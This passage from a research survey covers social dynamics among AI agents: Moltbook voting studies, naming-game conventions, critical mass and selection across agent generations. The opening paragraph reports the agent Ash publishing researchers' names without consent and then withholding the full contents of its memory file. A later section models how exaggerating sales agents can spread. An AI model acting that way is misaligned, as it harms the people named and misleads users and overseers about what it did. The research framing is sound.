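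In another case, the agent Ash made larger concessions over one conversation as it met repeated disapproval, though its weights did not change. Ash had published a document that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and rejected each remedy as insufficient. Ash offered to remove his name, then deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, and finally agreed to leave the server. It offered to delete its main memory file but later refused, and it would not show him the whole file, only a record of what it had removed. The concessions were partly obedience, because the researcher also said what he wanted, and a single message from Ash's owner reversed the decision to leave.

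### Approval on Moltbook

Moltbook, which launched in late January 2026, is a discussion site modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. The votes give researchers a public record of approval, which private conversations lack. An OpenClaw agent joins by installing Moltbook's instructions. It then regularly fetches a checklist from the site's server and works through it. Since early February, it has done this every 30 minutes.

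Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents move towards what earned them votes. They split each agent's posts into consecutive groups of, for example, ten. In each group they took the top 30% and the bottom 30% by score, and averaged the meaning of each set. With d for the distance between two such averages, their measure can be written as

net progress = [d(next group, bottom) − d(next group, top)] − [d(this group, bottom) − d(this group, top)]

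Suppose this group is 0.20 from both its top and bottom posts, and the next group is 0.30 from those top posts and 0.36 from those bottom posts. Net progress is then 0.06, which counts as movement towards the agent's successes. Random variation also produces positive values, so Li and colleagues shuffled the scores among the posts in each group and recalculated net progress. The real and shuffled results were almost the same for both meaning and wording.

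Li and colleagues also tested whether agents imitate the posts they comment on. For each comment, they compared the agent's previous 20 posts and next 20 posts with the post it had commented on. The later posts were no closer to that post than the earlier ones, and the results were largely the same for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. Agents did not move towards the site's average content either. The researchers describe this as interaction without influence.

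Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reached a different conclusion using records of 148,000 agents from the site's first month. Agents with the highest karma, the site's running total of approval, made about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one. For 71% of 9,214 agents, posts resembled the agent's description of itself less after the most upvoted post than before it, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

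Both sets of findings can be true. Approval could affect how much an agent says without affecting what it says, or the reverse. An agent that posts twice as often after a success, on the same mix of subjects, raises Feng and colleagues' share while its net progress stays at zero. An agent can also move away from its self-description without moving towards the posts that earned votes.

However, Feng and colleagues compared neither result with a shuffled baseline. If an agent's best post were equally likely to be any of its n posts, the share of posts after it would average (n − 1)/2n, which is 33% for three posts and nearly 50% for a hundred. The 60% is about ten points above chance, which could be because early posts attracted more votes, so that the best post tended to come early.

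The finding that agents drift from their self-descriptions has a similar problem. Feng and colleagues found that similarity to the self-description falls during an agent's first week, regardless of how well it does with votes. Automated posts from a token-trading scheme made up 57.2% of all posts in their data and 96% of those on 9 February. An agent that joined the scheme after its best post would appear to drift for reasons unrelated to approval. The criteria they list for the comparison do not exclude such posts.

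### Checklists and owners

The negative result has a weakness too, because agents can hardly respond to approval that seldom varies and may never enter their context. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and found that more than half of the posts had no upvotes. In many of Li and colleagues' groups, the top and bottom posts may therefore have differed by only a vote or two, or by none. The length of a post had almost no correlation with its upvotes (0.06). The checklist did not tell agents to look at replies to their own posts until about 1 March, after Li and colleagues had published.

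Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that the checklist and the site's other instruction files account for most of what the agents do. They compared activity before and after changes to these files.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February: limits on new agents | Actions on an agent's first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| 14 February: no cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum | Such posts per day there | 24,055 | 4,167 |
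| About 1 March: don't post merely because time has passed | Posts per day on the site | 33,868 | 17,616 |
| About 1 March: upvote whatever you enjoy | Comments with an upvote | 4.4% | 4.8% |

The paper concludes that agents follow hard limits and explicit steps in the checklist but ignore general advice. The last row is weak support for this. An explicit step raised upvoting by less than half a point, and there were only four days of data after the change. The study also had no comparison group. The limits on new agents came a day before the token scheme peaked, and the number of newcomers almost tripled, so the later arrivals may have been a different kind of agent that would rarely have commented even without the limits.

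Even so, the third row shows how easily other causes can be mistaken for influence between agents. Posting across the site fell by half within days. A new sentence in a file that all the agents read would explain the drop more simply than agents posting less because others did.

The signs of influence are stronger when the other agent's text is certainly in the context. Feng and colleagues report that 13.7% of comments under hostile posts were hostile, against 3.6% under other posts. Part of this difference may come from the subject, since a quarrelsome topic can provoke hostile replies without any imitation. The result does not contradict that of Li and colleagues, who looked at an agent's own posts, many of them written well after it had read the other agent's text.

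Owners can also tell their agents what to post, and nearly all of the 106,916 owners that Zerhoudi and colleagues identified had exactly one agent. Ning Li's 2026 study *The Moltbook Illusion*, cited by Feng and colleagues, used the timing of activity to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour and found that people had started many of the site's viral episodes. Other accounts were probably plain scripts. The busiest account still active at the end of Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, too short for a model to read a post and write a reply.

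Human steering could bias the studies in either direction. An owner who sees a post succeed and asks for more like it produces the rise that Feng and colleagues attribute to the agent. An owner whose instructions never change can produce the inertia that Li and colleagues found. Removing the accounts whose timing suggests human control would help, but it would not show how votes affect the remaining agents.

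Randomly assigning votes would test whether approval changes what agents post. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor on a website for people, where one random upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. On Moltbook, researchers could add votes to randomly chosen posts, make sure the scores reach the contexts of the agents that wrote them, and measure whether those agents' next posts resemble the ones that received the extra votes. Owners might still react to the added votes, so the test would need some agents whose owners had agreed not to intervene.

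## Conventions and tipping points

On Moltbook, it was hard to tell whether agents were influencing one another or following the same instructions. Laboratory games make it easier to tell by giving agents several equally good options. If the agents agree on one, the agreement must come either from their interactions or from preferences that an experimenter can measure beforehand.

A convention is a behaviour that each agent keeps because the others do, although several behaviours would work equally well. Driving on the left is a convention, since a driver would want to switch if everyone else did. Every convention is a Nash equilibrium, but many equilibria are not conventions, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would defect whatever the other did.

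*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) describes norms as conventions backed by social regulation or the threat of sanction. Driving on one side of the road, for example, is a convention that becomes a norm when drivers are fined for breaking it. A shared prior is a preference that agents had before they met, such as the defaults that copies of one model bring to a conversation. An experimenter can distinguish a shared prior from a convention by changing what the other agents do, because an agent that follows a convention will eventually change with them.

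### The naming game

In the naming game, agents meet in random pairs and try to use the same name as their partner. In the minimal version, each agent keeps a list of names. One agent in each pair says a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the other agent's list includes that name, both agents delete all their other names. Otherwise, the other agent adds the name to its list. Simulated populations that follow these rules end up with a single name.

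Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, replaced the fixed rule with language models. Each population consisted of 24 copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. In each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, shown in a new random order. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five meetings and included an instruction to maximise its own points. It described a game against one other player and did not mention a population.

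If a share q of the other agents use a letter, choosing it earns 150q − 50 points on average. The most common letter is therefore always the best choice. At the start, when all ten letters are about equally common, an agent loses about 35 points per meeting.

In 40 runs per model, every population came to use a single letter. This took about 15 population rounds, or longer with Llama 2, the oldest model. If a round has as many meetings as there are agents, as in the same group's later work, each agent needed about 30 meetings. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached consensus in a similar number of rounds, and populations choosing among 26 letters reached consensus too.

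Agreement within pairs is not enough to explain how a population moves towards one name. With only two names to choose from, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent that had just matched its partner repeated its name 99.4% of the time, and one that had just failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. If agents always followed this pattern, a Q agent and an M agent that met would swap names, and the number of agents using each name would never change. The population must therefore move towards one name through the exceptions, including any caused by how agents respond to older rounds in their memory.

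### Collective bias

Some letters won much more often than others in the experiment, and the favourites differed between models. If the agents had treated the letters as equivalent, each would have won about equally often. Shared priors explain part of the bias. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly picked A before they had met anyone. But Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no significant preference in their first choice from a list of ten letters without A, and their populations still favoured certain letters.

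Ashery and colleagues traced this to the first few meetings of Llama 3.1 agents that chose between Q and M. With an empty memory, agents chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is compatible with no preference. They chose M 48.7% of the time after one meeting and 56.3% after two. The tilt arose because the model treated mirror-image histories differently. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 84.8% of trials. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45.1%. Testing single agents without a memory cannot reveal such a preference, because it exists only in their responses to particular histories.

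Ashery and colleagues call the result collective bias. The raw version of Llama 3.1 also developed a strong bias by its second meeting, even though the names were random strings and it had no initial preference between them. The bias therefore did not come from the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant.

A small bias toward one option decides the outcome more reliably in a large group than in a small one, where chance often overrides it. If each agent independently chose M with probability 56.3%, M would be in the minority about one time in five among 24 agents, but less than one time in 10,000 among 1,000 agents.

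*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tested this at scale. Running thousands of language models for many rounds is expensive, so the researchers obtained each model's probability of choosing each of two words for each possible memory. With two words and five remembered meetings, there are at most 1,365 possible memories. Simulated agents then drew their choices from a table of these probabilities. The results closely matched those of populations that used the models directly.

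Across eleven word pairs and four models, interaction could amplify individual preferences, reverse them, or create preferences where single agents had none. For the pair "her" and "his", individual preferences were nearly identical across models, but populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The minimal naming game can amplify a bias but cannot create or reverse one.

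Above a certain size, every population that reached consensus chose the same word. This happened with as few as two agents for one word pair with Llama, while chance still affected the outcome among roughly 10,000 agents for one word pair with Qwen. A developer who saw varied outcomes in tests with 20 agents could therefore fail to expect the uniform outcome that 20,000 agents would produce. Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean a gap between the group's outcome and the individual agents' preferences, not a conflict with human values.

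### The pull of the majority

Agents can also converge when nobody rewards them for matching. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave each agent one of two meaningless options, split evenly across the group. One random agent at a time then saw a list of all the others and their current options, and replied with the option it wanted to support. Agents had no memory, and the prompt did not ask them to agree. The researchers swapped the labels at random to cancel small preferences for either one.

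Let m be the majority margin, the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. For nearly all of the ten models tested, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

(1 + tanh(bm))/2

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The parameter b is the strength of the majority's pull, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. At b = 0, agents choose either option with equal probability, and at very high b they always join the majority. The formula is the softmax rule from Q-learning, with m and −m as the values of the two options and 1/b as the temperature. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet that tend to align with one another.

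Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so that m is 0.2. If b is 0.8, the next agent chooses that option with probability 58%, which is less than its current share of 60%, so the majority tends to shrink. If b is 1.2, the probability is 62%, and the majority tends to grow. The group settles where the two agree, which means that

m = tanh(bm)

At b = 0.8 the only solution is m = 0, an even split. At b = 1.2 the even split is unstable, and the group settles at a margin of about 0.66, with 83% of agents choosing one option and 17% the other. The change happens at b = 1 and is a bifurcation, like those in learning dynamics.

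Full agreement requires a much stronger pull. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2b). A group of N agents therefore has about Ne^(−2b) dissenters at any time, which is less than one only if

b > ½ ln N

De Marzo and colleagues use this threshold, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below it, the group can reach full agreement only through a rare coincidence, and the expected wait for one grows exponentially with the size of the group.

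In 20 simulations with 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement every time, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, b also fell as the group grew, so agreement became very unlikely above a critical group size, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, b was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. When 150 Llama 3 agents failed to agree, the researchers repeatedly split them by opinion until the groups were small enough to agree.

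The critical size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. De Marzo and colleagues compare the sizes with the limit of about 200 relationships that Robin Dunbar proposed for people. Öz (2026) cautions in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that people also coordinate through language, institutions and shared goals, while these agents only saw a list of choices. De Marzo says in the same article that every model followed the same law, but the preprint reports an exception for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go slightly against small majorities. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so their critical sizes are weak evidence of the limits of current models.

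Researchers disagree about why the pull weakens in large groups. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this to a limit of perception. In its tests, agents always followed a 75% majority, whatever the size of the group, but became worse at detecting slight majorities as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference in simple counting tasks across models or list lengths, and they conclude that the weakening has to do with the social setting and the prompt. Both findings could hold if models can count a long list when asked to, but don't when asked for an opinion.

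Each agent in the naming game sees only its own last five meetings, however large the population, and most of the simulated populations reached consensus even with thousands of agents. The limits that De Marzo and colleagues measured may therefore apply mainly to systems in which each agent sees what all the others are doing.

### Critical mass

Once a population has settled on a convention, an agent that deviates does worse, so the convention can last indefinitely. It can still collapse if the share of committed agents, which use an alternative whatever the others do, exceeds a critical mass. This critical mass is about 25% in laboratory experiments with people and between 10% and 40% in theoretical models.

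The majority-pull rule shows why there is a threshold at all. Suppose a share c of the agents always supports the second option, while the others follow the rule and start out supporting the first. The margin in favour of the first option then settles where

m = (1 − c) tanh(bm) − c

As c increases, the majority shrinks slowly at first. At a critical value of c, the stable point near the old consensus merges with an unstable one, and both disappear. The population then moves to the only remaining stable point, which is close to full support for the second option. At b = 2, the critical value is about 16%.

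If the agents also have a slight preference for one option, it adds a constant to bm inside the tanh. The table gives the critical mass at b = 2 for different preferences.

| Chance of choosing the existing convention when the group is evenly split | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| 60% | 22% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 26% | about 0% |

A modest preference makes the critical mass twice as large in one direction as in the other, and an existing convention collapses by itself when the preference against it is strong. With a stronger pull and a larger preference, the critical mass can exceed one half.

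Populations of language models show all of these cases. Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with the same name, then added committed agents that always used a rival name. Of the two names, the one that won more often from a fresh start was also harder to displace. The share of committed agents needed to displace a name ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents.

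In *Indirect tipping* (September 2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues measured the critical mass for every pairing of eight emotion words, in both directions and with four models. In DeepSeek populations, a committed group of 3% was enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change needed more than 63%. Another pair was more balanced, at 21% and 29%. One word gave way to a rival spontaneously, and no committed group of any size could bring it back. For some pairs in Llama populations, the smallest committed group was enough to dislodge the existing word, but no group could firmly establish the other.

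The critical mass also depended on the number of agents. In small populations it could vary a lot between runs, because the agents had often met the same partners and had similar memories, so a few chance choices could tip the group. As the population grew, chance mattered less and the critical mass rose or fell, depending on the pair of words and the model, until it reached a stable value. How easily a convention can be displaced depends on the rival word, the model and the population size, so the 25% found in experiments with people is a poor guide to any particular population of language models.

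Flint and colleagues explain the differences by how quickly the challenger's basin of attraction, the set of population states that lead to it, grows as committed agents are added. In some pairs, a few committed agents are enough for nearly every state to lead to the challenger, while in others the existing word keeps most of its basin until the committed group is large.

### Movement, memory and time

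In the experiments above, any agent could meet any other. Shymanski and colleagues instead placed agents on a network, either a square grid or a ring with a few long-range links. These agents follow a simple rule and are not language models. Each ordinary agent counts the behaviours it sees among its neighbours, now and over the previous M time steps, and adopts the more common one, or keeps its current behaviour if there is a tie. Committed agents never change their behaviour, but they sometimes swap places with a neighbour.

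On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, an agent without memory adopts the new behaviour as soon as three neighbours show it. An agent that also remembers the previous four steps has 20 observations, and the new behaviour outnumbers the old only once three neighbours have shown it for four steps, so memory delays change. Movement speeds it up. Agents committed to the new behaviour may never surround anyone if they stay spread evenly over the grid, but if they move, they sometimes gather around the same agent.

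Shymanski and colleagues found that in many settings the new behaviour always took over eventually. This is probably because universal adoption is the only state the system cannot leave, since nobody remains to show the old behaviour. Committed agents can keep disturbing the old convention until a chance cluster converts enough neighbours. The researchers therefore also measured how long full adoption took, and found that movement was the main factor that shortened it.

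A measured critical mass can therefore depend on how long the experiment runs. For most models, Ashery and colleagues defined it as the smallest share that overturned the convention within 30 population rounds, and a smaller group might have succeeded within 300. The length of the run matters much less in very large, well-mixed populations, where chance fluctuations are too small to tip the population.

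### The data-leakage dispute

The training data of language models includes text about coordination games, and perhaps about the naming game itself. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that this exposure better explains the results of Ashery and colleagues. They showed models the experiment's prompt and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success and how the game would converge. A model identified the prompt as a coordination game, recommended repeating a successful choice and predicted rapid convergence on one action. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the observed behaviour is indistinguishable from memorisation of the training text. They also argue that consensus is trivial if agents keep the last name that matched.

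Ashery and colleagues responded in June 2025 with *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. When they asked several models whether they were playing against one player or a population, the models always answered one player. A model that thinks it has a single partner would benefit from sticking with the first name that matches. In a population, this would hinder consensus because different pairs start with different names. The swapping argument above supports the reply on this point, since repeating a name after a match and switching after a mismatch would leave the number of users of each name unchanged.

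The reply also argues that models following a script towards a remembered outcome would have ignored the committed minority and kept the established name. The models gave way to a large enough minority, which is good evidence against a remembered outcome, but they could still have been following a rule learned from their training text, such as copying their recent partners. Simulated agents with hand-written rules of this kind also give way to a large enough minority.

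The two sides partly answer different questions. Training must have shaped how a model responds to each possible memory, because the model has no other source for its responses. Flint and colleagues separate those responses from the group's behaviour by simulating agents that have only a stored table of response probabilities. These agents cannot recall how a naming game ends, yet their populations still converge, and some reverse their members' preferences, so a memorised group outcome is an unlikely explanation. The probabilities themselves may still reflect what the models have read about coordination games.

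Neither side's argument is easy to test decisively. Ashery and colleagues would have counted the failure of committed minorities as evidence against their view, but the minorities did not fail. They call the broader question of whether a prompt can override what a model remembers "difficult to test conclusively". Barrie and Törnberg's explanation implies that a model that had never read about coordination games would not form conventions in this way. Testing that would require training a large model on text without such material, which would be hard because conventions are so common in ordinary writing. An easier experiment would reward agents for choosing different names. If the models still converged on one name, they would be repeating a remembered outcome, but if they chose different names, they could be following either the payoffs or something they had read about such games.

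## Selection and copying between generations of agents

The agents in the naming game changed their behavior, but the researchers never replaced any of them. Selection, by contrast, depends on which agents people keep, copy or drop.

### When selection happens

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three requirements for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must differ, the differences must affect which members survive or reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, argue that deployed language-model agents meet all three. Agents differ because they run on different models and have different prompts. Users and developers favour the ones that do their tasks well. Later agents inherit traits from earlier ones because one model is the basis for the next or because one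 agent reads what another wrote.

Inheritance is the requirement for natural selection that AI agents are least certain to meet. Copying an agent's instruction files passes on everything in them, including notes the agent added itself. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that AI systems can inherit acquired traits in this way, unlike biological organisms. But a new model trained on new data may share little with its predecessor except the name. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, treat Lewontin's requirements as a matter of degree. They argue that natural selection explains less when rivals borrow one another's improvements, which tangles their lines of descent, and when engineers replace whole systems in large, planned steps.

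Selection occurs when agents are kept or replaced based on how well they perform, so competition alone is not selection. The two booksellers' bots competed for customers, but nobody replaced either bot because of its results. Selection can act on agents that never meet, as when a developer tests a hundred prompts separately and keeps the best ten.

A population's average behaviour can change because its agents learn or because selection changes which agents are in it. Suppose 50 of 100 sales agents exaggerate in 20% of their pitches and the rest never do, so the average is 10%. If users replace ten honest agents with copies of exaggerating ones, the average rises to 12% although no agent has changed its behaviour. It also rises to 12% if the exaggerating agents instead learn to exaggerate in 24% of their pitches. An observer has to follow individual agents to tell the two processes apart,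 because the averages are identical and the replicator equation can describe both.

### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose users keep 80% of honest sales agents from one generation to the next and 84% of exaggerating ones, and copies of the remaining agents fill the gaps. Since 84/80 is 1.05, exaggerating agents gain 5% on honest ones in each generation. If they start as 1% of the population, the ratio of exaggerating to honest agents after n generations is

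1.05ⁿ / 99

The two kinds are equally common when 1.05ⁿ equals 99, which gives n = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 generations. That is about three months if a generation lasts a day, or about 94 years if it lasts a year.

Exaggerating agents make up only 9% of the population after 47 generations, but 91% after 141. If agents were replaced daily, someone who checked after six weeks might conclude that the problem was minor.

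The calculation leaves out chance, which matters while a trait is rare. Suppose a single agent starts to exaggerate, and it and its descendants each leave 1.05 successors on average, with the number following a Poisson distribution, as is standard in such models. Its line then dies out about 91% of the time. With ten such agents, all ten lines die out about 37% of the time. A trait that starts in 1% of agents therefore has a substantial risk of dying out in a population of 1,000 but almost none in a population of 100,000.

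The calculation also assumes perfect inheritance. Suppose instead that rewriting prompts makes a fixed share of the exaggerating agents honest in every generation and never makes an honest agent exaggerate.

| Exaggerating agents turned honest per generation | Their long-run share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 4% | 16% |
| 5% | 0% |

A 5% advantage disappears if inheritance fails about 5% of the time, so it matters whether a successor is a copied file or a newly trained model.

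### Strategies that pass from one generation to the next

Vallinder and Hughes ran one of the early experiments on selection among language-model agents. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. In each round the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair, the donor, chose how much to give the other, who received twice that amount. No pair met twice, so a generous donor could be repaid only by other agents who knew what it had given. Donors therefore saw what their partner had given in its last turn as donor, what the recipient of that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds back.

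After each generation played the game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the next generation played. Averaged over five runs, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew richer over ten generations, which in this game means that they gave more. Those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those built on GPT-4o gave less and less. However, two of the five Claude populations failed to develop cooperation. Their first generations gave 44% and 47% of their resources on average, while those of the three successful populations gave between 50% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation develops only if the first generation's giving exceeds some threshold, but five runs are too few to establish this.

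In a variant of the game, a donor could give up some of its own units to destroy twice as many of its partner's. Claude agents did better when this option was available and used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

The experiment does not show that selection caused these trends. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This looks like mutation bias, a tendency for copying to change a trait in one direction regardless of which agents survive. The most successful Claude run had only six generations in which more generous agents were more likely to survive.

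### Arithmetic for a living

An experiment can measure mutation bias by including a population in which survival is random. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using populations of 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token the agent wrote cost 1 unit.

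Agents whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The neutral populations had no money, and two randomly chosen agents were removed each round. The agents never learned the payment rule or their results, and they had no memory, so no individual agent could adapt to the market.

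| Population | Correct answers, round 1 and round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 and round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost money | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Random survival | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

Each figure is an average over ten runs. In the market where tokens cost money, prompts came to include phrases such as "Silence is mandatory", and accuracy collapsed although nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. Agents that write out their working get more answers right, and the correlation between tokens and accuracy across all 1,751 agents was 0.82. Selection for short answers therefore also removed correct ones, because the two traits were what biologists call correlated. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

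The random populations improved too, from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this could be chance, or the model may tend to make prompts more thorough whenever it rewrites them. The same tendency may explain some of the rise to 94%, but probably less than the raw comparison suggests. The market that punished mistakes replaced only about 19 agents per run, against 48 in the random populations, so the model had fewer chances to rewrite prompts. The collapse in the other market is easier to interpret because any such tendency would have worked against it.

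In the market that charged for tokens, selection for shorter answers was still under way at round 25. An agent that wrote 160 tokens per answer still lost 60 units a round, so the average agent was heading for bankruptcy, and even shorter answers would have paid better. Pilgrim and colleagues designed the task to make the side effect easy to see, and they chose a known trade-off between length and accuracy. Users who check answers would not tolerate 10% accuracy, but many users cannot check them.

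### Which kind of agent takes over

Other recent experiments let cooperative and aggressive agents compete directly. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turn them into code. There were 25 strategies each for an aggressive, a cooperative and a neutral agent. Populations of 12 agents then went through a Moran process. At each step, the simulation copies one agent, favouring those with high scores, and replaces another agent with the copy, until only one kind remains. If scores made no difference, each kind would take over with a probability equal to its starting share, which gives a baseline for judging the effect of selection.

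The table shows how often aggressive agents took over in 500 simulations per setting, using the plainest of three prompts for strategies. "Errors" means that 10% of moves were the opposite of what the agent chose.

| Model | 4 of 12 start aggressive | 4 of 12, with errors | 8 of 12 start aggressive | 8 of 12, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
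| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Without errors, selection worked strongly against aggression. Claude's cooperative agents earned almost 3 points a round with one another, while its aggressive agents earned about 1.9 against cooperative agents, which evidently retaliated, and 1 against one another. Errors probably reduce this difference by triggering retaliation among cooperators. With errors and an aggressive majority, the results were close to chance.

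Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the outcome correlates most strongly with the provider, but the wording of the request seems to matter about as much. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and there were no errors, Claude's aggressive agents took over in 12% of simulations with the plain request, 32% when the game was disguised as a real-world scenario, and 59% when the model had criticised and revised its own strategies. With the plain request, the four models were only 24 percentage points apart.

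Selection had the opposite effect in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The study simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that followed a strategy written by one of three language models, with either a selfish or a collective attitude. The assistants played social dilemmas in groups of 4 or 64. Users then compared their results with those of a random peer and sometimes switched to the peer's model and attitude. In the larger groups, selfish assistants came to dominate the populations and everyone did poorly.

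Group size matters in one of the games, where each player keeps 1 unit or contributes it to a common pot that is doubled and split equally among all players. A contributor gets back half of its own unit in a group of 4, but only 3% in a group of 64. Players see only how many others contributed in the last round, so a contributor can punish a free-rider only by withholding from everybody. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, retaliation affects only the player who defected.

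Selection in this simulation was weak. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and a peer's payoff is 0.1 higher than an agent's, the usual form of the rule that Willis and colleagues applied gives the agent a 52.5% chance of copying the peer, and the peer a 47.5% chance of copying the agent. The kind of agent with the higher payoff therefore has an advantage of about 5% per generation, as in the sales example.

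*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) reports simulations in which language-model agents with selfish dispositions fared worst in every setting and the most cooperative agents survived most reliably. Reputation mattered in these simulations, as it did in the donor game. The experiments suggest that selection tends to favour cooperation where agents can recognise and respond to those who exploit them, and to erode it in large anonymous groups. Differences in models and selection rules may also contribute to the differing results, since no study varied these factors one at a time.

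### Inheritance through training data

Models also inherit from earlier models through text, because developers train new models on web pages, some of which today's models wrote. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, simulated this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, trained a second copy on text that the first had produced, and continued in this way. The quality of the output fell over the generations, a decline they called model collapse. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

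When each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output, rare content disappears first. If a fact appears in one text out of 1,000 and each generation learns from 100 texts, the fact is missing from the sample 90% of the time, and a model that never sees it cannot pass it on. Extreme values also become rarer. Suppose each model is a bell curve fitted to 100 numbers drawn from the previous curve. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is 1% too low on average, so after 69 generations the expected variance has halved. These are random losses in copying, like the extinction of a rare agent's line, and they occur without selection for any kind of text.

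Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and noted that the collapse experiments throw away the old data in every generation. On the real web, new text joins the old. They compared the two arrangements in a simple prediction model, linear regression. If each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds a new error of the same size, and the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, generation n's contribution is only 1/n of the pool, so its error moves the model by only 1/n as much. The squared errors then add up to

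1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds about 1.64 times the error of the first generation. Small language models and image generators that they trained behaved in much the same way, with quality falling under replacement and holding roughly steady under accumulation.

The reply depends on keeping the original human data in the training set. It also assumes that this set grows with every generation, which a developer with a fixed budget may be unable to afford. Both studies leave out selection among texts. People publish the outputs they like and delete the rest, so the next model learns from a filtered sample. This could protect quality if people filter for accuracy, but filtering for appeal could spread exaggeration, as it did when El and Zou trained models on the messages an audience preferred.

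### Capability that buys more capability

Some arguments about AI and economic power rest on a proposed feedback loop in which capable agents earn more, and the earnings pay for more computing power and better models, which make the agents more capable still. Suppose earnings rise with capability to the power a, capability rises with spending to the power b, and each agent spends all it earns on its capability for the next round. An agent that is g times as capable as another will then be g^(ab) times as capable a round later, so its lead grows if ab is greater than 1 and shrinks if ab is less than 1. With ab equal to 1.2, a 10% lead grows to 80% after ten rounds and to a factor of 39 after twenty. With ab equal to 0.8, it shrinks to 1% after ten rounds.

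There is evidence for some of these links. More capable agents can earn more by extorting simpler learners, as the shaping agents described earlier did. Accurate agents also prospered in the arithmetic market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, however, the agents that got more answers right went bankrupt, so whether capability raises earnings depends on what customers pay for and can verify. On the return on spending, agents that used more tokens were more accurate in every population that Pilgrim and colleagues studied, but those agents made no choices or purchases.

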